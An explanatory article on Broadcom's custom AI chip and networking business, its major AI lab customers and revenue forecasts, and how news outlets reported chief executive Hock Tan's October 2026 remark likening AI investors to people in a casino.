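# Broadcom's AI chip revenue and Hock Tan's warning that AI investors are "in a casino"

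## How Broadcom earns money from AI companies

Broadcom is a semiconductor and software company that develops custom chips for a handful of companies building large AI models. It also sells the networking equipment that connects those chips. Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the three months to 2 August 2026, including $16.7 billion from AI chips and networking. The rest came from business software, including VMware, and from chips for uses such as broadband, storage and wireless devices. In September 2026 the company forecast that its AI revenue would roughly double in each of the next two years. In October its chief executive, Hock Tan, compared many AI investors to people in a casino.

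The chief executive, Hock Tan, is also Broadcom's president and presents its results to analysts each quarter. In September 2025 he said he would lead the company until at least 2030, according to a news item that Longport reposted, so he expects to be in charge when the dates in the forecasts arrive.

The forecasts use Broadcom's fiscal years. Broadcom's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with US regulators, defines a fiscal year as ending on the Sunday closest to 31 October and names it after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2027 therefore began on 2 November 2026.

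### What a custom AI chip is

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are processors that do many simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia sells the same GPU to many buyers, who run whatever models they like on it. A custom AI chip is designed around one customer's models and how that customer runs them. Broadcom calls its custom accelerators XPUs.

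AI companies need accelerators for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. Nvidia's Rubin processors handle both, while Jalapeño, the chip OpenAI developed with Broadcom, handles only inference (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*, 2026).

Because Jalapeño is not built for training, its engineers could design it for a narrower problem. When a user sends a request, the model first reads the prompt, and the speed of the chip's arithmetic limits this step. The model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which is limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. A chip that is good at the first step can sit idle during the second. To reduce waiting, Jalapeño's engineers tried to keep data close to the circuits that use it and to keep each request within one connected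 group of chips. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, on three publicly available models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Those systems belong to the generation before Rubin, so the results do not show how Jalapeño compares with Nvidia's newest hardware.

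Specialisation also has drawbacks. Each new family of models needs new low-level software before it runs well on the chip, and the customer needs engineers who can write it. Tan told analysts in June 2026 that a bank that bought XPUs would have to build its own software before it could use them, and that few companies outside the AI industry try, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Custom chips also do not remove the need for GPUs. OpenAI plans to keep using Nvidia's accelerators widely for both training and inference.

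### Who does which part of the work

The customer decides what the chip has to do and, to varying degrees, designs its architecture. Broadcom turns that plan into a design a factory can make. It also contributes components it has already developed, including circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed, connections to stacks of fast memory, and packaging that joins several pieces of silicon into one unit.

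Broadcom outsources the manufacture of most of its chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produced about 95% of Broadcom's wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, in fiscal 2025, according to a summary of Broadcom's filings by Medici List. TSMC also makes Jalapeño, using what the industry calls a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Other contractors assemble and test the finished parts. Broadcom keeps its own factories mainly for specialised products, such as the lasers that send data through optical fibre.

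Jalapeño has another partner, the electronics manufacturer Celestica, which OpenAI (2026) credited with the circuit boards and the racks that hold the chips. Broadcom's annual report also lists racks among its AI products, but Tan answered "No rack. It's all chips" when an analyst asked in June 2026 whether the company would be selling them.

Networking is the other source of AI revenue. A large model runs across thousands of accelerators that have to exchange data constantly, and Broadcom sells the switches and optical parts that carry the traffic. Companies that use Nvidia GPUs also buy these products, so Broadcom earns money even from data centres that don't use its accelerators. Networking made up almost 40% of AI revenue in the quarter to May 2026 and about 27% in the next quarter. Tan told analysts in June to expect around 30%.

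### The four main customers

Six companies buy XPUs from Broadcom. Tan has described the programmes of Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI in detail. He did not name the other two customers on either of his summer results calls, and in June he expected their first shipments late in 2026. In the quarter to August, XPUs brought in about $12 billion, which was 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue and roughly two-fifths of its total revenue.

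Broadcom and its AI customers measure compute in gigawatts, or billions of watts, of electric power drawn by the hardware. OpenAI rates one Jalapeño chip at 700 watts, so a gigawatt would run about 1.4 million of them if all the power went to the chips. The real number is lower because servers, switches and cooling also need electricity. The unit is convenient because data centres often run short of power, and because chip counts are hard to compare across generations.

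**Google** has used custom chips for about ten years. It runs its own AI models on an accelerator called the tensor processing unit, or TPU, and also offers TPUs to outside companies through its cloud business. In April 2026, Google and Broadcom signed a long-term agreement under which Broadcom will develop and supply future TPUs. A separate agreement for networking and other components can run until 2031. Both agreements appear in Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Google is also working with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, which is developing one version of the newest TPU, and Tan conceded in June that he expected Google to use several suppliers.

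**Meta**, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses its own line of accelerators, MTIA, for inference and for recommendation, the ranking of what users see. Tan told analysts in September 2026 that Meta had been working on XPUs for about three years, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, an English and Chinese transcript of the call. This does not imply three years of large sales, because he also gave a figure of two or three years for OpenAI, whose first chips left Broadcom only that summer. He expected production shipments of an MTIA chip in the quarter to 1 November 2026, with three generations to follow one another by the end of 2027.

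**Anthropic**, which develops the Claude models, gets Google's TPUs through Broadcom, not a custom chip of its own. In September 2025 Tan announced an order worth more than $10 billion from a customer he would not name, and press reports guessed it was OpenAI. Three months later he identified the buyer as Anthropic, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. By the summer of 2026 Broadcom was delivering TPUs for Anthropic in high volume. A much larger expansion begins in 2027, but Broadcom said in the April filing that the amount of capacity used will depend on Anthropic's "continued commercial success".

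**OpenAI**, which develops ChatGPT, is the newest source of revenue among the four. It unveiled the Jalapeño chip with Broadcom on 24 June 2026. Getting from the first design to the version sent to the factory took nine months. The plan was to start using the chip by the end of the year.

Broadcom's revenue from OpenAI up to that point is not public. Tan told analysts that Broadcom shipped Jalapeño in the quarter to August, but he gave no sum and used the phrase "high volume" only for Google and Anthropic. In late August OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production. In October the first chips were still due to enter service later in the year, with wider use in 2027, according to 龙's *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Broadcom's revenue from OpenAI so far is probably small compared with its revenue from Google and Anthropic. Broadcom will publish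 its next results on 9 December 2026, but it does not usually report sales by customer.

### The path of a dollar

Suppose an investor pays one dollar for new shares in an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops the most advanced models. The lab spends some of it on staff and research and some on computing. Tan expects the labs to run their own data centres in time, but for now they rely heavily on other companies' data centres, so the computing money goes to whoever owns the chips. The owner may be a cloud company or a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that borrows money to buy the chips.

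The owner pays Broadcom for the chips around when they arrive, while the lab pays the owner over the years it uses them. Somebody has to cover the gap, either with its own cash or by borrowing. If the owner borrows, a lender's money pays Broadcom first. The investor's money comes later, when the lab pays to use the chips, and helps repay the loan. In June 2026 Broadcom set up a platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance chips for Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. Broadcom has also taken on some of the risk through loans and guarantees, so it can remain exposed to a lab after the sale.

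On 2 August 2026 customers owed Broadcom $13.7 billion, equal to about six weeks of revenue, which gives a rough idea of how long it waits for payment. That figure covers the whole company, including software, and individual AI contracts may differ. Broadcom can also deliver chips well before they are used, because they need a finished building and a power supply. Tan said in September that some of the chips in Broadcom's forecast might not be in operation by the end of the period, even if all of them had shipped. Broadcom can therefore record revenue from a sale before the lab has earned anything from the hardware.

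Broadcom's semiconductor business had a gross margin of about 67% in the quarter to August, so about 33 cents of each dollar of revenue went on making the products. Broadcom paid this to TSMC for wafers and to other suppliers for memory, packaging and assembly. Another 6 cents covered research and other running costs, leaving 61 cents as operating profit, on a measure that excludes items such as share-based pay. These are averages for all Broadcom's semiconductors. Custom accelerators such as TPUs are less profitable than its networking chips, in part because they contain so much bought-in memory, so suppliers get a larger share of the revenue from them. Broadcom is responsible for paying these suppliers and has to arrange supplies far in advance. By September 2026 it had secured enough for its forecasts through fiscal 2028.

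Google and Meta can pay for chips with earnings from their large, profitable businesses, chiefly advertising. Tan said in September that four of his six customers were financially secure enough to fund their own purchases. The exceptions were Anthropic and OpenAI. Amie Thuener, Broadcom's chief financial officer, described their problem as a gap between the cash coming in now and the large sums they have to spend up front.

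The labs do have paying customers, and the usual measure of that income is annualized revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. *‘They are in a casino’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a reported figure of $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of September 2026. If that figure is based on a single month, OpenAI sold about $4.2 billion of services that month. It did not necessarily collect $50 billion over the previous year, and the figure does not subtract costs. Until revenue covers both running costs and new hardware, the labs need investors and lenders to make up the difference. Broadcom is becoming more exposed to that need for outside funding, since Tan expects Anthropic to be its largest XPU customer in 2027 and OpenAI its second largest in 2028.

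## What Hock Tan said in Singapore and how it was reported

Hock Tan spoke about the labs' need for outside money on Monday 12 October 2026, at a conference held by the bank DBS in Singapore. It was the bank's first Asia Future Forward Conference, for executives and investors, with sessions on AI, investment and leadership, according to DBS's *Navigating Asia's Momentum* (2026). Hock Tan shared a panel with Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of Intel, whose central processors work alongside AI accelerators in data centres.

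No recording or transcript of the panel appears to be public, and neither Broadcom nor DBS appears to have clarified the remarks. The remaining sources are news reports, most of which reuse quotations from Bloomberg and CNBC, so several articles with the same sentence may depend on one reporter's notes. The reports also omit the questions the two men were answering, which makes their remarks harder to interpret, especially the one about the casino.

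### Investors, OpenAI, AI users and capital

"A lot of investors have no clue what they are investing in," Tan said, according to the Bloomberg report that Osmonbekov quotes. He said they "set very extreme expectations" and then discover that it is "almost like they are in a casino". Deutscher (2026), in *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event*, read this as a comment on the sharp swings in AI share prices. Tan was criticising how people invest. His remark does not by itself imply that AI companies will fail, since a company can do well even when many of its shareholders are guessing.

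Tan said of OpenAI, whose annualized revenue had reached a reported $50 billion, "For now it's still losing money because they're spending a lot on training." He did not predict whether or when the losses would end. He said the revenue "doesn't tell anything at this point", except that selling the most advanced models offers "a lot of potential revenue growth".

Journalists summarised this differently. Osmonbekov wrote that Tan accepted the revenue as a sign of a viable business model, though not as a guarantee of profit. In *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 wrote that revenue growth did not mean the business model had proved itself. Tan's quoted words are closer to the second summary, because he granted that the labs could sell much more but did not say they could do so at a profit.

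He also criticised the companies that buy AI services, saying many were "wasting money" on experiments when they should have been working out where AI brings a return. He compared them to a child whose parents pay for $10 worth of tokens at a video arcade. The child spends them all within ten minutes and has not "learned anything". The comparison works as a pun, because AI labs often charge business customers for each token of text.

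Deutscher reported that Tan thought a sizable part of the AI labs' revenue from businesses came from pilot projects. A company can stop paying for a pilot that isn't useful without disrupting its work, so this revenue is less dependable than revenue from a service that employees use every day. Tan wanted the labs to find more customers who earn something back from their spending. The reports give no figure for the share of revenue that comes from pilots, so his view of pilot revenue was a supplier's impression of the market, though Tan has unusually close contact with the labs.

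Finally, he warned that a lack of capital "might be the biggest constraint" on the AI industry, ahead of shortages of memory, other chips or electricity. 郑 (2026), in *博通、英特尔CEO警告资金成为AI扩张瓶颈*, reported his reasoning that the industry had hit one supply bottleneck after another over the previous two years, but that new capacity would relieve some of them. The memory shortage might be over within a year, the wafer shortage might ease in 2028 or 2029, and power supply would improve as new infrastructure came into service. Manufacturers can build more factories when memory is scarce, but investors who doubt that they will get their money back may demand better terms or stop investing.

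Lip-Bu Tan agreed. He said that if there was a challenge ahead, "it's capital and the cost of capital", and that in the longer run people would want a return on their investment. DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, also said markets were reassessing the risk of financing AI after so much spending, according to 李.

Both chip executives had practical reasons to be thinking about money. Intel had raised about $20 billion in August by selling new shares. 龙 noted in *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告：资本已成AI最大瓶颈* that Broadcom was trying to raise more than $50 billion from investors including Apollo and Blackstone to pay for OpenAI's custom chips. Hock Tan therefore had direct knowledge of how willing lenders were in the market he was describing, although he did not say in any of the published quotations that Broadcom's talks were going badly.

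His four warnings fit together, although the reports do not show him presenting them as one argument. Labs that lose money depend on investors, who need some reason to believe that the revenue will last, and pilot projects are a weak one. Investors with extreme expectations may also leave quickly after a disappointing result, and the labs would then have less money for chips.

### Demand for compute and what could slow it

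On the same panel, Hock Tan said that demand for computing infrastructure exceeded supply and that the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030. If it does, it will outlast the period covered by Broadcom's AI revenue forecasts, which run to the end of fiscal 2028, in late October 2028. There is no report of him lowering those forecasts on the panel.

Deutscher reported that Tan expected the wafer shortage to ease in 2028 or 2029, but that the wider shortage of compute could last into 2030. The two predictions are compatible because an AI data centre also needs memory, a finished building and a power supply, so compute can remain scarce after chips become easier to buy.

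Customers may want more compute than they can pay for. A lab might want five gigawatts but have the money for two. 박 (2026), in *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본"*, similarly wrote that the industry's growth could slow if buyers cannot raise the money for chips, even if manufacturers produce enough of them. Tan could therefore expect strong demand while worrying about capital. Analysts disagree about whether he could hold both views and still be confident in Broadcom's forecasts.

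Tan did say, according to 李, that demand itself could slow markedly if businesses and consumers adopted advanced models less quickly than expected, or if the models stopped improving. Broadcom has little control over either condition. Slow adoption would reduce the need for inference chips, because fewer people would be using the models. If the models stopped improving, labs would have less reason to pay for larger training runs, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for the newest model.

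Lip-Bu Tan's outlook was similar but covered a shorter period. He thought a marked slowdown was unlikely in the next two or three years and that hardware would stay scarce during that time. After that, he said, growth would depend on whether businesses could use AI to become more efficient and make measurable gains. He also thought that growth in memory chips might slow before growth in other chips.

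He also raised competition from China. He said Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM cost less per token, were spreading very fast and were already "good enough" for some uses. Hock Tan's published remarks do not cover this, but it is relevant to his question about OpenAI. If customers can do the same work with a cheaper model, a lab that charges more may have to cut its prices or lose business. The effect on chip suppliers is less clear, because cheaper models also run on accelerators and lower prices may lead people to use AI more.

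### How the headlines differed from the quotations

Editors chose different parts of the panel for their headlines. Bloomberg's was about Tan likening many AI investors to casino gamblers, while CNBC led with the risk that a shortage of capital would hold AI back. *Fortune*, which published Osmonbekov's article, combined the casino and "no clue" remarks. In Hong Kong, *AI晶片需求續強 博通英特爾高層齊稱未見泡沫* (李, 2026, not the Wallstreetcn journalist) reported in its headline that demand for AI chips remained strong and that both executives saw no bubble.

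The Hong Kong headline is hard to match to anything either man is known to have said. The remarks that Osmonbekov and Deutscher quoted don't include the word "bubble", so "no bubble" may be an editor's summary of the two men's confidence about demand. The headline also leaves out Tan's casino warning, which appears in the article's opening lines.

The English-language headlines went further than the quotations in the opposite direction. Tan's published words do not include "gamblers". He spoke of "a lot of investors" and said it was "almost like" they were in a casino. *Fortune* shortened its headline for the page title, describing AI investors in general as simply "in a casino".

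The reporting differed more from Tan's remarks on the subject of profits. *Fortune* wrote in its one-sentence summary that investors were betting on AI companies that "might not end up profitable", which was its own wording. Tan said that OpenAI was losing money "for now" and that its revenue did not settle the question. The summary is not false, since a company whose profitability is unproven might never make a profit. But a reader could easily take it as a prediction of failure, and Tan left the outcome open.

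Some reports also gave a firmer version of his comment about capital. In English he said that capital "might be" the biggest constraint, and 郑 kept that hedge in Chinese. The headline on 李's Wallstreetcn article had no hedge, and 龙 quoted Tan as saying he thought capital was the biggest constraint. Tan may have said it both ways during the discussion, or the "might" may have been lost in translation.

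### Whom he meant by the casino remark

Bloomberg presented the casino remark as a criticism of people who invest in AI without understanding it. MarketWatch's *Was Broadcom CEO bullish or bearish on AI?* (2026) pointed to another version in the Hong Kong Economic Journal, in which Tan compared investors who sell because of short-term data, such as the OpenAI revenue figure that had moved markets the week before, to gamblers.

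The two versions imply nearly opposite warnings. If Bloomberg was right, Tan was worried about people who buy AI investments with too much hope and too little knowledge. If the Journal was right, he was complaining about people who sell too readily, and in effect defending AI shares, including Broadcom's.

The events of the previous week make the Journal's version plausible. Newspapers had widely put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $68 billion in late September. The *Financial Times* then reported that the company had told investors it was about $50 billion, and chip shares fell. The Journal's *OpenAI披露年化收入僅500億美元 低於早前預期* cited an unnamed CNBC source who said the higher number had included total revenue from OpenAI's partners. At least part of the $18 billion difference therefore came from counting the partners' revenue. An investor who sold because OpenAI seemed to have lost that much business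 would have misread the data.

Tan's comment about OpenAI also fits this reading. If the revenue figure "doesn't tell anything" about profits yet, it is a poor reason to sell shares in a hurry. Deutscher's link between the casino remark and swings in share prices is also consistent with it.

Other evidence favours Bloomberg's account. "No clue what they are investing in" is about what investors know, and it applies to buyers as well as sellers. The Hong Kong article by 李 also linked the casino comparison to investors' poor understanding of the industry. Bloomberg's account included direct quotations in English, while the Journal's reached English-speaking readers through one paraphrased sentence in MarketWatch.

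Bloomberg's version is therefore better supported, but the "no clue" and casino quotations reached other outlets as separate fragments, which journalists joined with their own words. Tan may have said something between them that changed whom he meant. He may also have meant both groups, because people who do not understand an investment are likely to sell it at the first surprising number. MarketWatch asked Broadcom and DBS for a recording or transcript, which would probably show whom he meant.

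Market commentators soon disagreed about the comments. Rich Privorotsky, who heads a European trading team at Goldman Sachs, said that the press had taken them "wildly out of context", because both executives had described exceptionally strong demand. His complaint about the headlines is fair, but it does not show which investors Tan was criticising. Wolf Richter, who writes the financial blog Wolf Street, thought the remark contained an essential truth because returns on AI spending remained uncertain.

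Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, shared a post about the remarks on his social network, X, and wrote, "No crying in the casino." 三立新聞網's *不懂AI就投資！博通CEO批像賭徒 馬斯克酸「這句」* (2026) took him to mean that people who make risky AI investments have to accept the losses. The joke fits either version of what Tan said.

### The fall in chip shares

The Hong Kong article by 李 made the remarks public at 6.10 pm local time on 12 October, more than three hours before trading began in New York. By the end of the day, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, had fallen 2.7%, according to 박. SOXX, an exchange-traded fund that holds chip shares, fell 3%. The falls in individual shares below come from 郑, except Intel's, which comes from 龙.

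| Company | Main products | Change on 12 October |
|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | Flash memory | −5.97% |
| Arm | Processor designs | −4.15% |
| SK Hynix (shares traded in the US) | Memory chips | −4.02% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −3.88% |
| Seagate | Hard drives | −3.80% |
| Intel | Central processors | −3.20% |
| Western Digital | Hard drives | −2.60% |
| AMD | Central processors and GPUs | −2.28% |
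| Broadcom | Custom AI chips and networking | −1.88% |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | −1.69% |
| Nvidia | GPUs | −1.29% |

The selling continued the next day. In Seoul, SK Hynix was down more than 7% and Samsung more than 5% during trading on 13 October. MarketWatch reported at 4.29 am New York time that SOXX had fallen a further 2% and Broadcom another 1%, but this was before the main trading session, so the figures do not show how the day ended.

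MarketWatch noted that people were citing Tan's comments as a reason for the falls on both days. The timing fits, but the pattern across companies is not clear evidence that the casino remark caused the falls. Broadcom fell less than the index, although one might expect a warning about AI investors from its own chief executive to hurt it more than most. Memory and storage companies did worst, with the five in the table falling by an average of about 4%, compared with 2.4% for the other six.

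Comments made on the panel could explain the losses among memory makers more simply. Hock Tan had said the memory shortage might be over within a year, and Lip-Bu Tan had said growth in memory might slow first. Memory makers can charge high prices while their products are scarce, so either comment gave their shareholders a reason to sell. The comments could also help explain why SK Hynix and Samsung fell so sharply in Seoul. They explain the losses among hard-drive makers less clearly, since neither man's reported comments were about hard drives.

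Investors were already nervous before the panel. After the news about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia fell 2.9% on Thursday 8 October, AMD 3.9% and Intel 5.3%. All three fell by more that day than on 12 October. On Friday 9 October, Firmus, an Australian data centre company backed by Nvidia, withdrew its planned stock market listing because investors showed little interest at the price it wanted. 박 thought the fall on 12 October came partly from worry about AI spending and partly from profit-taking, in which investors lock in gains by selling shares that have risen.

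## Broadcom's AI revenue forecasts and the orders behind them

Broadcom's AI revenue doubled between the first and third quarters of fiscal 2026, and the company expected it to grow by 30% in the fourth. That quarter ended on 1 November, and Broadcom will publish the results on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026). The first row below comes from Broadcom (2026), the second from Broadcom's June release and the last two from its September release.

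| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | AI revenue | AI growth on a year earlier | Total revenue | Adjusted operating margin | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, to 1 February | $8.4bn | 106% | $19.3bn | 66% | $8.0bn |
| Second, to 3 May | $10.8bn | 143% | $22.2bn | 67% | $10.3bn |
| Third, to 2 August | $16.7bn | 221% | $29.6bn | 68% | $13.7bn |
| Fourth, to 1 November (forecast) | $21.7bn | 236% | $34.8bn | 66% | No forecast |

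The adjusted margins leave out share-based pay and the cost of writing down assets from past acquisitions, which together come to about $4 billion a quarter. With those costs included, the operating margin was 44% in the first quarter and 54% in the third.

Broadcom expected its gross margin to fall to 73% in the fourth quarter, from 78% a year earlier, as XPUs made up more of its sales. Operating margins have held up because operating expenses have hardly changed. On an adjusted basis, the company spent about $2.1 billion a quarter on research and administration while its revenue rose by half.

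Free cash flow, the money left from operations after spending on buildings and equipment, was $31.9 billion over the first nine months. Customers' unpaid bills rose from about five weeks of revenue in November 2025 to six in August 2026, which reduced free cash flow slightly. That is a small increase for a company growing this fast and does not suggest that customers were struggling to pay.

### How the outlook grew

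In December 2025 Tan said Broadcom had a backlog of $73 billion in AI orders to deliver over the following 18 months. Harlan Sur, an analyst at JPMorgan, said on the June 2026 results call that investors had expected the deliveries to be spread evenly over six quarters. Deliveries came sooner, and Sur estimated that Broadcom would ship about 80% or more of the backlog within fiscal 2026, according to MarketBeat's transcript.

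By March, Tan was forecasting more than $100 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2027. He expected Anthropic to take more than 3 gigawatts of TPUs that year and OpenAI to deploy more than 1 gigawatt of its own chip (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In June Tan repeated the $100 billion figure and kept his forecast for fiscal 2026 at $56 billion. Broadcom had just reported record AI revenue, but its shares fell, according to Value the Markets' *Broadcom (NASDAQ: AVGO) Posts Record AI Revenue, Shares Fall*. Investors may have been disappointed that Tan raised neither target. They may also have been disappointed that he said the company would supply only chips, after earlier indicating that it would sell complete AI systems, which bring in more revenue than the chips inside them.

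Sur told Tan on the June call that his $56 billion forecast looked too low. Tan had said that AI revenue would double from the first half of the year to the second, and Sur thought this implied more than $60 billion for the year. Tan replied that AI revenue in the first half was about $19 billion, so doubling that in the second half would bring the year's total close to his forecast.

In September Tan raised the fiscal 2026 AI revenue forecast to $58 billion, though his view had hardly changed. Third-quarter AI revenue and the fourth-quarter forecast add up to $38.4 billion, exactly twice Broadcom's AI revenue in the first half.

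That day, Broadcom forecast AI revenue of about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028. Tan also said the company was on target for adjusted earnings of more than $30 a share in fiscal 2028. It had earned $7.81 a share on that basis in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026.

Broadcom's AI revenue must grow much faster to reach the fiscal 2028 target than the fiscal 2027 one. If it was $21.7 billion in the quarter just ended, growth of about 12% a quarter would bring in $115 billion over fiscal 2027, which looks modest after the 54% growth in the third quarter. To reach $230 billion in fiscal 2028, AI revenue would then have to grow by about 23% every quarter, to about $76 billion in the final quarter. Actual growth will be less steady, but fiscal 2028 is clearly the harder year.

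### How Tan built the forecasts

Tan told analysts in September that Broadcom begins its forecasts with how much compute each customer asks for. It then works out with the customer which sites will have land, power and a finished building, because slow construction often determines when chips can enter service. Finally, Broadcom compares the result with its own supplies of advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and substrates, the small boards that chips sit on. Substrates have been so scarce that Broadcom is opening its own factory for them in Singapore in fiscal 2027.

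The forecast is therefore lower than what customers have asked for. Tan said "we can ship significantly more" but wondered whether customers could install the chips on time. Servers also need ordinary system memory, which Broadcom does not necessarily supply, and customers that cannot find any will have to wait. Tan promised to raise the forecast if Broadcom could secure more supplies.

Some analysts on the call found the outlook conservative, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked what could raise the fiscal 2027 figure. Tan replied, "Whatever I tell you, you guys go on and bring a bigger number."

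Vivek Arya of Bank of America had the opposite concern, that cloud providers might prefer different chips. He pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI often depend on these companies for land, power and buildings, and that some of them have links to Nvidia. Tan replied that the labs would run their own data centres as soon as they could. That only partly answers Arya, because the forecasts end in October 2028, and a lab that builds its first large data centres after that date will have relied on other companies' data centres throughout the forecast period.

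Tan's caution was also mostly about construction and supplies. He did not say he had lowered the forecast in case a lab failed to raise enough money. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked how much of the labs' compute in fiscal 2028 would need Broadcom's financing platform, and when that money would be in place. Tan replied that Anthropic's credit would change once it had listed its shares, and that OpenAI's position was less clear. Amie Thuener, the chief financial officer, said Broadcom would consider each deal separately. Neither gave a timetable, according to StatementDog's transcript. The forecasts may allow for building delays but not for a shortage of capital, the constraint Tan stressed in Singapore a month later.

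### What a gigawatt is worth to Broadcom

The hardest part of the forecast to check is how much revenue Broadcom expects from each gigawatt. On the September call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein added up the customers' plans and got about 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. He divided the revenue forecasts by those totals and got $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. He said competitors had suggested about $40 billion per gigawatt for their own products.

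Tan agreed that customers wanted about 30 gigawatts over the two years, but said that "somewhat less" would probably enter service in that time. He said it was best to read the forecast as meaning that Broadcom would ship about $350 billion of AI semiconductors, whether or not customers had installed all of them. (StatementDog's transcript has "won't ship", but CRN quoted him as saying "will", the only version that fits the forecast.) He took the low revenue per gigawatt as proof of his claim that XPUs cost less than half as much as GPUs.

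Later in the call, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how revenue per gigawatt would change with newer chips. Tan said it would stay between $20 billion and $30 billion, because newer chips cost more but also use more power, so a gigawatt powers fewer of them. The low end of that range is about twice Rasgon's figure, and nobody asked Tan to explain the difference.

The forecast looks more cautious if Broadcom earns more per gigawatt. At $11.5 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom would have to supply all 30 gigawatts to bring in $345 billion. At $20 billion it would need to supply only about 17, and at $30 billion fewer than 12. On Tan's figures, around half of the planned hardware could arrive late without Broadcom missing its target.

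Neither figure fits all the evidence. If Broadcom expected to supply only 12 to 17 of the 30 gigawatts, "somewhat less" was an odd way to describe it. Morningstar's *Broadcom*, a note to investors on the Jalapeño chip, equated 20 gigawatts for the two labs with about $200 billion of revenue, which is closer to Rasgon's estimate. The $35 billion that Broadcom's partners raised for Anthropic's first gigawatt points the other way, although it may pay for more than Broadcom's products. The accounting calendar does not explain much either. Shipments in November and December 2028 will fall into fiscal 2029, but Broadcom also ships chips before customers switch them on, which brings revenue forward.

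### What each customer plans to buy

Tan described the plans for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in gigawatts and gave a rough sum of money for Google. The table compares these figures with the firmest commitment Broadcom has disclosed for each customer.

| Customer | Plan for 2027 | Plan for 2028 | Firmest commitment disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 GW | A further 10 GW | Agreement for access to 5 GW from 2027, depending on its commercial success |
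| OpenAI | 1.3 GW | Over 5 GW | "Contractual commitment" for 1.3 GW in 2027 |
| Google | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs | Long-term agreement for a "very substantial" sum |
| Meta | Part of 3 GW by the end of 2028 | The rest of the 3 GW | Order for 1 GW, with delivery from the second half of 2027 |
| Two unnamed customers | Not given | Not given | $6bn of purchase orders by June 2026 |

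Anthropic's plan has grown the most. In March Tan expected Anthropic to take more than 3 gigawatts in 2027. In June he said a new agreement would give it access to 5 gigawatts "beginning in 2027", so some could arrive later. By September he expected Anthropic to deploy all 5 in 2027, on top of the 1 gigawatt Broadcom was supplying in 2026. He also said he had "clear line of sight" to 10 more in 2028.

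OpenAI's plan is smaller but rises more steeply, from 1.3 gigawatts to more than 5 in one year. It also depends on the successor to Jalapeño, which was still in development, because Jalapeño would provide only part of the compute in 2028. Broadcom was getting close to sending the successor's design to the factory, and a serious fault at that stage could delay production. But Tan said that Broadcom had consistently taken Google's TPUs from definition to production without having to redo the design.

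Google has the longest record of large purchases, but the size of its future orders is hard to determine. Tan said in September that he planned to deliver tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year for several years, as SiliconANGLE also reported. Taken literally, "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion a year, or 17% of the forecast for fiscal 2027 and 9% of the forecast for fiscal 2028. When Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked in June whether Google had agreed to a fixed amount or a share of its purchases, Tan said only that the commitment was very large in dollars.

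Google could also give more of the work to MediaTek. Tan stressed in September that Broadcom was already shipping its version of the newest TPU while MediaTek, which had started earlier, was not. Arya asked why Google, given that it was short of compute, was not buying more from Broadcom, but Tan discussed only the two labs in his answer. Subtracting the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta from Rasgon's 30 gigawatts leaves roughly 6 for Google and the two unnamed customers together. At his price, that would be worth about $65 billion over two years, which is consistent with tens of billions a year from Google.

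Meta has agreed to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and has ordered the first gigawatt, including networking as well as XPUs. Because delivery starts only in the second half of 2027, Broadcom will probably get most of the revenue in fiscal 2028. At Rasgon's price, the full 3 gigawatts would bring in about $35 billion, or a tenth of the two-year forecast.

The risk with Meta is more about engineering than money. SiliconANGLE reported in March that some analysts were worried about the development of Meta's next MTIA chip. The chips have to follow one another quickly, so a delay to one could hold up the next. Tan said in September that the programme was on track.

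The other two customers matter less for now. Their $6 billion of purchase orders would cover about 5% of the forecast for fiscal 2027 if Broadcom delivered everything that year.

The labs therefore account for most of the planned growth, with 6.3 of Rasgon's 10 gigawatts in 2027 and 15 of his 20 in 2028. Broadcom has not said what share of its revenue comes from them. If AI revenue is proportional to gigawatts, Anthropic alone would provide half of it in fiscal 2027. If only XPU revenue is proportional to gigawatts, and networking makes up the other 30% of AI revenue, Anthropic's share would be about a third. Tan told analysts in September that he was "so glad" to have only six customers, since each data centre involves so many possible bottlenecks. But Broadcom has few other buyers for these chips if one of the six changes its plans.

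### How firm the orders are

Broadcom earned $35.9 billion of AI revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. The forecasts for the next two years are less certain than that figure, and some parts of them are much less certain than others.

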